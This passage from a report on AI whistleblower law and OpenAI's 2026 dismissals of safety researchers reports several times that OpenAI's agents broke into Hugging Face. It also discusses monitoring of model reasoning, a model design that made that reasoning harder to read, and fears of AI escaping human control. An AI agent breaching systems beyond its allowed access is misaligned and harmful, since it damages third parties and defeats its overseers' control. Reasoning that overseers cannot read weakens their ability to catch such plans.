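| Consequences of retaliation | State penalty of up to $10,000, plus the employee's own lawsuit | A fuller set of remedies for the employee, and no forced arbitration |

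The most important difference is that the federal test sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch point out in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" test for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe to meet it. The evaluator's concern about 49 deaths would easily pass. The concern of an employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in, but could not show that it might cause $1 billion in damage, might also pass. Speculative dangers, such as a future loss of control, might still fail.

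Luskin wrote in 2025 that the bill covered contractors, but Sayidali and colleagues credit that protection to a nearly identical amendment that Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed in June 2026. Either way, the contracted tester would have a much better claim under the federal amendment than he has in California.

The bill would also stop companies from using contracts signed before a dispute to force an employee into private arbitration. Someone who had signed OpenAI's General Release might then be able to bring her case in public court instead of in a confidential hearing for which she would pay half the cost.

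Grassley and Coons offered their amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought in August that this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. As of early December 2026, Congress was not known to have enacted either version. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found in September that lawmakers were more willing to regulate AI than before, but that the process might still be slow.

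### Federal attempts to override state law

Congress could also weaken SB 53. Under its own terms, the act does not apply where federal law preempts it, or takes priority over it.

In November 2025, some members of Congress wanted to use that year's defence bill to preempt state laws on the risks of AI. California Attorney General Bonta and a bipartisan coalition of 36 attorneys general opposed the idea (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). On 11 December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations. The order also threatened to withhold broadband funding from states that kept them, San Francisco Public Press reported. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so the administration would have to persuade a court that SB 53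 conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published the most detailed proposal from Congress, a draft called the Great American AI Act. Trahan had pressed OpenAI about its whistleblower policies two years earlier. The draft would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, it would require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it.

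The draft has its own whistleblower protections, so AI staff would not necessarily be worse off if it passed. Much would depend on whether courts treated sections 1107 to 1107.2 as AI regulation or as ordinary employment law. Section 1102.5 would survive because it applies to every industry. But if SB 53's transparency rules were frozen, the marketing employee would have no violation to report when her company failed to publish a safety document. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that House members introduced a separate bill in July with the draft's audits and transparency reports.

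SB 53 remained in force in November 2026, when Ziosi reported that it had already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

### The Attorney General's reports from 2027

From 1 January 2027, California's Attorney General must give the Legislature and the governor anonymized, aggregated information each year about the reports covered employees have made. The Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, public safety or an employee's confidentiality.

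The figures will miss a lot because the Attorney General has to count only the reports from covered employees that he has reviewed. They will not include complaints made through a company's internal channel, and they do not have to include a marketing employee's report under section 1102.5. A total of zero could mean that developers are behaving well, that staff trust their internal channels, or that people do not know whether they are covered. If the total is very small, the Attorney General might also have to say very little about the reports, because even an anonymous summary can identify someone on a team of five.

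California's Department of Technology must also recommend by the same date whether to update SB 53's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". These definitions determine which companies the law applies to. Legislators did not ask the department to reconsider the definition of "covered employee" or the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries.

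## What studies show about gag clauses and speaking up

The letter's signatories claimed that confidentiality agreements stop AI company staff from voicing concerns. No published study appears to have tested this on AI staff, for example by comparing people who signed OpenAI's exit agreement with people who refused. But economists have studied what happened in other industries when states restricted such agreements, and how workers respond to unenforceable contract terms.

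### When states restricted secrecy at work

The #MeToo movement revealed that companies had used secrecy agreements to hide sexual harassment. California, New Jersey and Illinois then barred employers from using such agreements to conceal illegal conduct at work. In *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2026) studied how these laws affected reviews on Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers.

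The study used millions of employer reviews. *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026), a summary by the Upjohn Institute, Sojourner's employer, reports that the average rating fell by about 6%, which would take a company from 3.5 stars to about 3.3. Mentions of harassment rose 24%, and reviewers wrote roughly 8% more about their employers' faults but no more about their merits. Negative information increased most in industries where non-disclosure agreements are common.

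Fear of punishment probably explains some of the earlier silence, because reviewers also became less likely to hide details about themselves. Ratings fell mainly at companies that already had poor ones, which makes sense if the agreements had been hiding real problems. In a 2022 draft, Sockin and colleagues also found that work-related complaints to federal agencies rose.

The three states acted while harassment was prominent in the news, which may have made some workers more critical. Comparing industries reduces this problem but does not remove it. Economists in this field also tend to count non-disparagement clauses as NDAs, so their results cannot show which kind of term does more to keep people quiet. The laws freed workers to discuss only illegal conduct, so they would not have helped the researcher whose company lawfully skipped a safety test.

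Studies of workplace safety come closer to her situation. *Non-Disclosure Agreements, Whistleblowing, and Workplace Safety* (Cheng, Li and Yang) compared changes at facilities in states that restricted non-disclosure agreements with changes elsewhere. After the restrictions, whistleblowers prompted significantly more inspections by the federal workplace safety agency. An early draft of *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent* (deHaan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that workplace safety improved after states passed such laws. If both results hold, the extra inspections came from more reporting rather than more danger, and employers responded by making work safer.

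The signatories hoped for roughly this at AI companies. But a safety inspector can recognise an unguarded machine and order the owner to fix it, whereas California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene over a dangerous model that breaks no law.

Press coverage is harder to interpret. In *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Hostead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found more news about companies, and more negative news, after states restricted nondisclosure agreements. They acknowledge that journalists may also have tried harder to get information. The Associated Press, for instance, covered California's bills while legislators were still debating them.

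Restricting confidentiality agreements can also have drawbacks. *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market* (Chen, Ma and Zhang, 2026) found that startups hired fewer women after states weakened such agreements, although they also promoted more women. The companies seem to have avoided people they thought might bring a complaint. An AI developer could similarly avoid applicants who have criticised the industry, and a law about contracts would not prevent this.

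The Deborah L. Rhode Center on the Legal Profession (2026) found that California's STAND Act, which limits secret settlements of sexual harassment and assault claims, did not cause the dramatic harms that critics predicted. It also found that forced silence could leave survivors isolated, struggling to find work and afraid that someone would enforce their agreements.

### Clauses that no court would enforce

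OpenAI's non-disparagement clause could have affected employees even if it was unenforceable. The best evidence on the effects of unenforceable clauses comes from noncompetes, which forbid workers from joining or starting a rival business. Some states refuse to enforce noncompetes, so economists can study how these clauses affect workers where they have no legal force.

In *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, Starr, Prescott and Bishara (2020) used nationally representative data on 11,500 people in the US labour force. Workers with noncompetes changed jobs less often, and those who moved were more likely to join a company that did not compete with their old one. Both patterns held even in states that do not enforce noncompetes. These are correlations, and people who accept noncompetes may already have been less inclined to leave.

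One explanation is that workers do not know the law. Prescott and Starr (2024) found in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* that employees tend to believe even clearly unenforceable noncompetes are binding. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, about 75% of employees in states that enforce noncompetes thought they were enforceable, as did about 70% in states that do not enforce them.

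Prescott and Starr then told some employees whether their noncompete was enforceable. The information changed what they believed and what they expected to do. But an unenforceable noncompete still seemed to affect whether they would take a new job. They may have worried about being sued anyway, or felt they should keep a promise.

This suggests that a lawyer's opinion that the clause was void would have led only some of OpenAI's former staff to speak up. A promise from the company not to enforce it should work better, since the company is the one that would sue. Jacob Hilton revealed his agreement the day after OpenAI released former staff from the clause.

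A legally doubtful clause might also deter criticism more than it deters job changes, because someone who ignores a noncompete at least gets a better job.

### Who exposes wrongdoing, and what happens to them

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news reports per case to find who had set off the scandal. For the collapse of the energy company Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the press called the whistleblower.

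Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC. In healthcare, employees exposed 41%, compared with 14% in all other industries. The likely reason is that healthcare companies do a lot of business with the government, and federal law gives people who report fraud against the government 15 to 30% of what it recovers. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average, more than 25 times what Kokotajlo thought he was giving up. Healthcare differs from other industries in other ways too, but the gap remained after the economists allowed for several of them.

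Employees who could not claim a reward often faced severe consequences for speaking up. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of the employees who gave their names, 82% alleged that the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. Many told reporters, "If I had to do it over again, I wouldn't."

Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the employee protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had any effect. That should worry supporters of SB 53, which protects some whistleblowers but pays them nothing. But Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002 and the study's sample ended in 2004, so the protections had little time to work. Over the same period, the share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24%, after a new professional standard gave them more responsibility for finding fraud.

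The sample includes only frauds that were exposed, so it leaves out any that employees kept quiet about and nobody else noticed. Some of the frauds credited to the press may also have been revealed by employees who secretly tipped off a journalist.

Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, studied whistleblowing cases drawn at random from public lists of notable ones, covering 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Whistleblowers suffered retaliation in 57 to 67% of cases (a range, because some records were incomplete), and fear of it had discouraged people in more than 40%. At least 87% of whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons, and 27% partly for money. Rewards were rarely available, so the 27% figure probably understates how much they could motivate people.

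Half of these whistleblowers made their first report inside the organisation, but more than 80% made their last report to an outsider. *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal from AIWI, cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of award recipients first tried to resolve the problem internally. Both figures are some evidence against the fear that staff with a right to warn would go straight to the press.

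Beri and Baker warn that their sample leans towards famous people whose reports succeeded. Only 13% of the people in it sought anonymity. In a database of 22 cases at frontier AI companies, described in AIWI's *Publications*, 16 of the whistleblowers (73%) are anonymous. The two teams chose their cases differently, but anyone planning a reporting channel for AI staff should probably expect most users to hide their names.

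### Experiments on rewards and approval

In real cases, people who report differ in many ways from people who stay silent, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of incentives. Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning incentives at random. In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo had laboratory participants play employees whose manager broke the law in a way that benefited the firm and harmed society. The economists varied whether reporting earned a reward, whether the public could judge the employee's choice, and whether the public knew about the harm.

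Rewards made people substantially more likely to report and did little to weaken their wish for approval. Public judgement encouraged reporting when the public knew about the harm and discouraged it when the public did not.

The second result is discouraging for AI researchers. Someone who warns that a future model could escape human control describes a harm that nobody has seen and that many experts doubt. If she behaved like the participants, the prospect of public attention would make her less likely to speak up.

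Payment can also discourage reporting. Fiorin (2021) asked 2,040 employees of Afghanistan's education ministry to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance, and offered some of them money for reporting absences. Rewards could reduce reporting when people felt it was wrong to take money for harming a colleague. An AI researcher might feel the same about being paid to report her own team, though perhaps less so about reporting an executive's decision.

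A laboratory game gives good evidence of an effect's direction but not of its size. Participants play for small sums and never need a reference from the manager. They also know that the manager broke the law, whereas an AI researcher may have to decide for herself whether a lawful release is dangerous. Butler and colleagues offered money for reporting, while OpenAI threatened people's existing wealth if they did not promise silence. Nobody can estimate from such a game how many researchers would keep quiet to protect $1.7 million. The healthcare frauds provide some of the missing evidence, because real employees with millions of dollars at stake responded to rewards in the same direction as the participants.

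### What AI company staff report

AIWI interviewed current and former insiders at frontier AI companies for its 2025 campaign. According to *Call on AI Companies*, many did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. AIWI was campaigning for companies to publish their policies, and its interviews cannot show how common these problems are.

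*SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return*, by Ganz and AIWI founder Koch, reports on an AIWI survey of frontier AI company employees. Every respondent was "Not Confident At All" or "Not Very Confident" that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. The article does not give the number of respondents, so it is unclear how widely the view is shared. If ten randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, as many as a quarter of their colleagues could still plausibly disagree, compared with about 3% if there were a hundred respondents. People who volunteer for a whistleblowing group's survey are also not a random sample.

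Even if the result is right, it concerns trust in government, not contracts. An employee who is free to speak may stay silent because she expects nothing to happen as a result. Beri and Baker found that such doubts were common among whistleblowers in other industries.

The University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* reports interviews with AI and software engineers in technology, finance, chipmaking and research. The engineers could readily identify ethical risks but often lacked the authority or support to act on them, a problem that better exit agreements would do little to solve.

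AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks what concerns people have, which channels they know about and what stops them from speaking up. To keep out impostors, it includes questions that only an insider should be able to answer. AIWI promises not to rank companies, which gives respondents less reason to flatter or punish their employer. Every question is optional, including the one about their employer, so comparisons between companies may be impossible. AIWI plans to publish a report on the results.

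### How outsiders rate the policies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores the whistleblowing policies of nine developers on 29 points, each from 0 to 10. The institute based most of the points on international standards and added some for AI, such as protection for reporting a breach of a company's safety framework. It used public documents and the companies' survey answers, with a cut-off of 3 June 2026. Separately, outside experts graded each company's governance, including how it had treated whistleblowers.

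| Company | Average policy score (out of 10) | Investigation process | AI-specific protections | Governance grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 3 | 10 | B |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | 5 | 9 | C- |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 6 | 6 | C |
| Meta | 4.7 | 2 | 8 | D+ |
| xAI | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | D- |
| Mistral | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | F |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | F |

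A single answer can change the order of the top three, so that order is not a good basis for choosing an employer. OpenAI scored zero for anonymous two-way communication, although its policy lets the Compliance team send questions to an anonymous employee through the hotline. Full marks there would raise its average to about 5.6. Google DeepMind scored zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, although it told the institute in 2025 that it did so. It may have answered differently in 2026, but full marks there would raise its average to about 6.0 and put it first.

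The institute gave zero wherever it had no information, so a low scorer such as DeepSeek may have an internal policy that outsiders cannot see. For the high scores, the institute had to assume that companies described their own policies truthfully.

The more informative result is that none of the nine companies earned a point for measuring whether its reporting system works, or for checking for retaliation in the year after an investigation. The institute considers it good practice, among other things, to have an anonymous staff survey in which at least 70% agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear, but its evidence on the nine companies includes no such survey.

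Meta's score of 4.7 shows the risk of relying on written policies. The company received it while enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy who had written a memoir about the company. An emergency arbitration ruling barred her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta's enforcement also makes other technology workers' fear of such clauses look more reasonable.

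The experts judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba had records that did not match their policies. Two of the seven panelists had already taken a side in this debate. Stuart Russell endorsed the Right to Warn letter, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which sponsored SB 53. A panel that included an industry lawyer might have been more lenient, though the panelists' views do not make the grades wrong.

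### From ordinary firms to AI developers

The reviews, the safety inspections and the noncompete surveys all suggest that restrictive contracts change what workers do, and the fraud cases and laboratory experiments both indicate that money affects who reports. These findings have not been tested on highly paid researchers who know about a danger that breaks no law.

The effect could be larger for an AI researcher than for a Glassdoor reviewer, who rarely has most of a family's wealth tied up in the company under review. AI is also a small industry, where a critic may need former colleagues' goodwill to find another job. But the effect could be smaller, because many AI researchers can afford a lawyer and some care enough about the danger to accept a loss. The informal pressures that Beth Barnes described would remain whatever the contract said.

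OpenAI's decision to release its former staff from the gag clause on 23 May 2024 allows a rough test of whether such clauses keep people quiet. A researcher could count public criticisms of OpenAI by people who had signed the exit agreement, before and after that date, and compare them with criticisms of Google DeepMind by its former staff. Hilton and Saunders would both count as evidence of an effect, since they had signed the agreement and then signed the letter within two weeks of the release. But Leike resigned and Vox published its articles in the same ten days as the release, and either could have prompted former staff to speak even if their contracts had stayed the same.

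## The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI as a test

OpenAI released its former staff from the non-disparagement clause in May 2024, which made it safer to criticise the company after leaving but did not protect employees who raised concerns while they still worked there. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed at least four employees who had opposed a product launch or pressed the company on safety. It denies dismissing them for their views.

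### Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024

OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov about a month before Vox's first article, following an internal investigation. Aschenbrenner was a researcher on the superalignment team, and his case shows how the company treated a critic before the reforms. Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent time on the safety team. Both had allegedly leaked confidential information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*, which relayed a report by The Information. Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what they had supposedly leaked.

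Aschenbrenner disputed the allegation, saying he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The document is not public, so outsiders cannot judge whether it was harmless.

Aschenbrenner thinks the real reason for his dismissal was a security memo he had sent to the board after a major security incident. In it he warned that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and algorithmic secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, summarised by thezvi, he said that human resources had called this worry racist and unconstructive, and that OpenAI had told him the memo was why it was dismissing him and not just warning him. He also said that before his dismissal OpenAI had questioned him about the superalignment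 team's "loyalty" to the company.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. The two accounts conflict about a conversation that only a few people heard.

OpenAI accused Aschenbrenner of breaking his duty of confidentiality. The non-disparagement clause could not have affected him until he left, and section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code would have helped him little, because weak security against spies is not obviously illegal. If he had written the memo in 2026, he could have argued that SB 53 protected it, provided he had reasonable cause to believe that stolen weights could lead to a catastrophe. The brainstorming document would still have had no protection, because SB 53 does not cover disclosures to outside researchers.

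### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

In early January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team. She had opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT produce erotic content, because she thought it could harm users. In February the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had told her she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex. She said the allegation was completely false. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

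She had criticised a product inside the company, which was arguably part of her job, and OpenAI did not accuse her of telling anyone outside about it. The rule most relevant to her objection was OpenAI's own policy on raising concerns. OpenAI did not publish the broader version of that policy until 12 January. Under the October 2024 version, objections to product launches went back to the teams that managed the subject, which was little help to her because she led such a team and had lost the argument.

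SB 53 had taken effect only days earlier, and it gave her no claim even if her account is entirely correct. She objected to an erotic chatbot, which is very unlikely to meet the law's threshold of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people in one incident.

Her case is also the hardest of the four to judge from outside. A company has to investigate a complaint of discrimination whoever is accused, and it usually has to keep the details private. It would help to know whether the colleague complained before or after she began to oppose the launch, and who decided to dismiss her.

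### Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and the company let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Tomek Korbak was the technical point of contact for that investigation and that Mikita Balesni also worked on it. Jasmine Wang was a program manager on the safety team and, by the three researchers' account, coined "pacing" as a word for slowing down the most advanced AI so that safety work can catch up. More than a thousand staff at leading AI companies used the term in a petition that July.

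The three had campaigned inside OpenAI to keep its models easy to monitor. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer that can read it may catch a bad plan early. Balesni said he had worked with OpenAI's executives and board on an agreement between companies to keep this reasoning understandable.

On 1 September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for the source, according to Free Press Journal, which relayed the Wall Street Journal's reporting. Security staff called the three into meetings that month, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers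 from demanding access to personal messages, but it exempts misconduct investigations.

The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood. The security team found that someone had set messages to delete automatically in at least some of the chats with him.

OpenAI dismissed all three around 1 October. It said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported. It has not said publicly what the information was or who received it. The researchers say they each heard a different explanation:

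| Researcher | Reason given, by the researcher's own account | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job. OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. |
| Wang | She opened an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. She opened the email by accident and reported it within minutes. |

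On 8 October the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. They denied being the source of The Information's article or acting improperly with METR. They said dismissals "executed and communicated so abruptly" were making their former colleagues afraid to speak. Most of their requests concerned the company's future conduct. They asked OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor its models, keep its promise to bring outside evaluators into the company, and let its safety researchers talk openly with those elsewhere. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR or restrict what auditors could see.

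OpenAI had answered some of this a day earlier. In an internal memo it gave NPR, an unnamed research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not dismiss employees for raising concerns. On 9 October the company said publicly that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals were not about "safety concerns or speaking out", Chan reported.

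### How strong each side's account is

OpenAI had good reason to take a leak about Astra seriously. A rival could use the design of an unreleased model, and even the Right to Warn letter said companies should be able to protect such trade secrets. OpenAI also had a wider security problem that autumn, when authorities arrested one of its engineers for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room.

The disappearing messages slightly weaken the researchers' case. Many people use the setting for privacy, and using it is not evidence of what they wrote. But someone who handles sensitive material for an outside audit would be wise to keep a record, and the deleted messages might have cleared the researchers. Greenblatt's employer was helping to investigate the break-in, so OpenAI staff could have had proper reasons to contact people there, though that would not have entitled them to discuss Astra's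 design.

The strongest evidence that OpenAI tolerates safety advocates is how many of them it employs. Hundreds of them signed the July petition, and there is no sign that the company dismissed anyone for signing. If it had wanted to punish support for a slowdown, it could have dismissed many others. It may still have been less tolerant of the few who were most active and had the closest ties to outside groups.

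OpenAI's explanations are also vague on the most important details. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. But it told NPR that the mishandling "went beyond" the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of the complaint. Korbak says the work with the group was the only reason he heard. METR, which would know what he sent it, declined to comment.

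Wang's case is different because she accepts that she opened the email, and the dispute is about how much that mattered. If she did report the mistake within minutes, immediate dismissal looks harsh for an error that OpenAI's IT staff helped cause. OpenAI says each of the three broke its rules more than once, so it may have other complaints about her that it has not made public.

On the day news of the dismissals broke, the progressive news site Common Dreams published *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026), which quoted a campaigner who accused Altman of "allegedly firing the very people hired to keep us safe". Koch and two co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers, made a more careful argument in a commentary for Fortune. On 12 September Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Later that month OpenAI's president, Greg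 Brockman, signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Two days later, OpenAI dismissed the main contact for one of its evaluators.

The contrast is embarrassing for OpenAI, but the timing is weaker evidence than the commentary implies. Security staff had already questioned the researchers in September, so the dismissals probably came just after the accord because the investigation ended then. A promise to give METR access also does not authorise every employee to decide what METR or Redwood should see. The commentators' broader point, that an evaluator depends on staff being frank with it, is harder to answer. Staff have now seen a colleague lose his job, by his account, because of how he talked to an evaluator.

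### From leaving the company to sharing information

The 2024 reforms visibly changed what happened after the dismissals. Under OpenAI's old contracts, Korbak, Balesni and Wang could have lost their vested equity for breaching confidentiality, or been able to keep it only by promising never to criticise the company. Instead, about a week after they left, they publicly accused OpenAI of dismissing them on a pretext, and it replied with a statement. Their complaints, as reported in the press, do not include any threat to their equity.

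The case of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, also shows how much former staff can now say. The break-in at Hugging Face contributed to his decision, according to NPR, and he warned publicly and before lawmakers that AI could escape human control. No non-disparagement clause seems to have prevented him from speaking, since Anthropic had said the previous year that its agreements contained nothing that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. He still owed Anthropic confidentiality, but a person can argue that the industry is heading for disaster without revealing confidential information.

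Coxon's resignation is evidence that a researcher can now leave a leading AI company and criticise the industry freely. In April 2024, Kokotajlo believed that doing so would cost him about $1.7 million. The resignation does not show that Anthropic treats critics better than OpenAI does. Anthropic never had to decide whether to keep Coxon, because he chose to leave, and it is not known to have suspected him of a leak.

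The people OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were current employees, and the dispute concerns what they shared with outsiders while doing their jobs. Rules about such sharing are much harder to reform than an exit agreement. Journalists could print the non-disparagement clause, and OpenAI could cancel it by messaging former staff, with almost no harm to its business. No AI developer could cancel its confidentiality rules in the same way, and few of its critics want it to.

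Outside audits make those rules harder to follow. Suppose an evaluator investigating a break-in asks an OpenAI researcher why nobody noticed the agents' plans in time. An honest answer might be that a new model's design makes its reasoning hard to read. The evaluator needs to know this, but it is also a detail of an unreleased product. The company may call the answer an unauthorised disclosure, but a researcher who refuses to give it may be hiding the most important cause of the incident.

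OpenAI's policy lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, so whether Korbak committed misconduct under it depends on what the company had authorised. A written agreement on which subjects METR could ask about, and who could approve exceptions, would have protected both him and OpenAI. None has become public. If one exists, it would do more to settle his case than either side's statements have.

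The Right to Warn letter had proposed a partial solution, an independent organisation that could hear staff's concerns. OpenAI never named such an organisation, though METR is an obvious candidate. If OpenAI's policy had let staff take risk-related concerns to METR, a researcher could have discussed a danger there even if it fell outside the audit. The policy would still not have covered private chats about model designs with a friend at another organisation, if any took place.

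SB 53 leaves the same gap. It would not protect messages to METR or Redwood, even about a real and imminent danger, because neither is among the recipients it covers. The law might better protect what the three said inside the company. They worked on safety, so they have a good claim to be covered employees, and a model's escape from its developer's control is one of the law's catastrophic risks. But they would have to show that they had reported a specific danger to someone with authority over them or the power to correct it. Years of arguing for a general principle, such as keeping AI reasoning readable, might not be enough.

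Two other OpenAI employees may have a better case if the company ever punishes them. Months before the break-in, they warned executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from members of Congress that relays this account from the New York Times. The warning was specific, internal and about a gap in testing, which is the kind of report OpenAI's 2026 policy encourages. The two employees seem to have been right that better monitoring mattered, since OpenAI said on 29 October that its new monitors had flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the incident.

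Constantin does not name them or report what happened to them afterwards. If they still work at OpenAI and have suffered no harm, that is modest evidence that staff can raise concerns safely, but not that executives act on those concerns.

### Why motive is hard to prove

Under California law, a dismissed whistleblower can win without proving that the employer's explanation is false. The state's Supreme Court settled this in *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson, who worked for a paint manufacturer, reported that his supervisor had told him to tint slow-selling paint the wrong shade so the company would not have to buy it back from a retailer. The company later dismissed him, saying he had missed his sales targets. The court held that he could win even if his sales were poor, provided his report had contributed to the dismissal and the company could not prove that it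 would have dismissed him anyway.

SB 53 uses the same test. Balesni called his dismissal "pretextual", meaning that OpenAI's stated reason was only a cover, but he would not need to prove that in court. He would need to show that he made a protected report and offer some evidence that it contributed to his dismissal. Aschenbrenner's account, if he could prove it, would be close to ideal evidence on the second point, because he says OpenAI told him that the memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned.

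The rule also means that OpenAI could win even if some executives were glad to see the researchers go. If the company dismisses everyone who opens an executive's email without permission, Wang's views on slowing down AI would make no difference. A judge would want to know what happened to other people who did the same thing. If a salesperson who opened the wrong inbox and reported it within minutes got only a reminder about company policy, Wang would have a strong argument. The public does not have OpenAI's records of how it handled such cases.

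Outsiders have to rely on weaker clues, and several of them fit either account. OpenAI's silence about the details could mean that its evidence is poor, but a company with good evidence would also avoid specifics, because describing the leaked information could spread it further and a public accusation could bring a defamation lawsuit. Similarly, the lack of written reasons could mean that OpenAI has something to hide or just that its lawyers are cautious.

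All three dismissed researchers worked on safety, which is also a reason to suspect retaliation, but OpenAI could have ended up questioning mostly safety researchers without any initial hostility to their work. An investigation into a leak about monitoring would start with the people who knew and cared most about monitoring and who often talked to outside experts.

This is a problem even if OpenAI acted in good faith. The people best able to warn outsiders about a model are also the most likely suspects when something leaks, and their colleagues can see that. Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". She has an obvious interest in seeing it that way. But an employee who cannot tell whether the three broke a rule, or which one, may well decide it is safer to stop talking to evaluators. OpenAI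 could reassure staff who had not done the same thing by explaining clearly what the researchers did wrong, without revealing the secret itself.

### Congress and the courts

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissal of "apparent whistleblowers". They asked for a promise that OpenAI would not dismiss staff who share safety information, and for answers to 11 sets of questions by 13 November. According to Constantin, they asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

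Those are better questions than the ones Senator Grassley sent in August 2024. A full answer about what the researchers shared could show whether OpenAI was protecting a trade secret or objecting to ordinary contact with other safety researchers. But OpenAI could refuse, because only a committee can issue a subpoena. It also has a poor record of answering such letters fully. Casar had written to the company before, and the Democrats complained that its 31 August reply did not mention the two employees who had warned executives about monitoring.

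The letter also asked OpenAI to keep its most capable models on hold until independent oversight was in place. The company had already paused training, testing and tool use for those models.

By early December 2026, OpenAI did not appear to have published answers, and the press had not reported a lawsuit by any of the three researchers. Employees in California generally have years to sue over retaliation, so the researchers still have time to decide. A lawsuit would let their lawyers demand OpenAI's investigation file and question the people who decided to dismiss them, although much of this could stay private if their contracts require arbitration.

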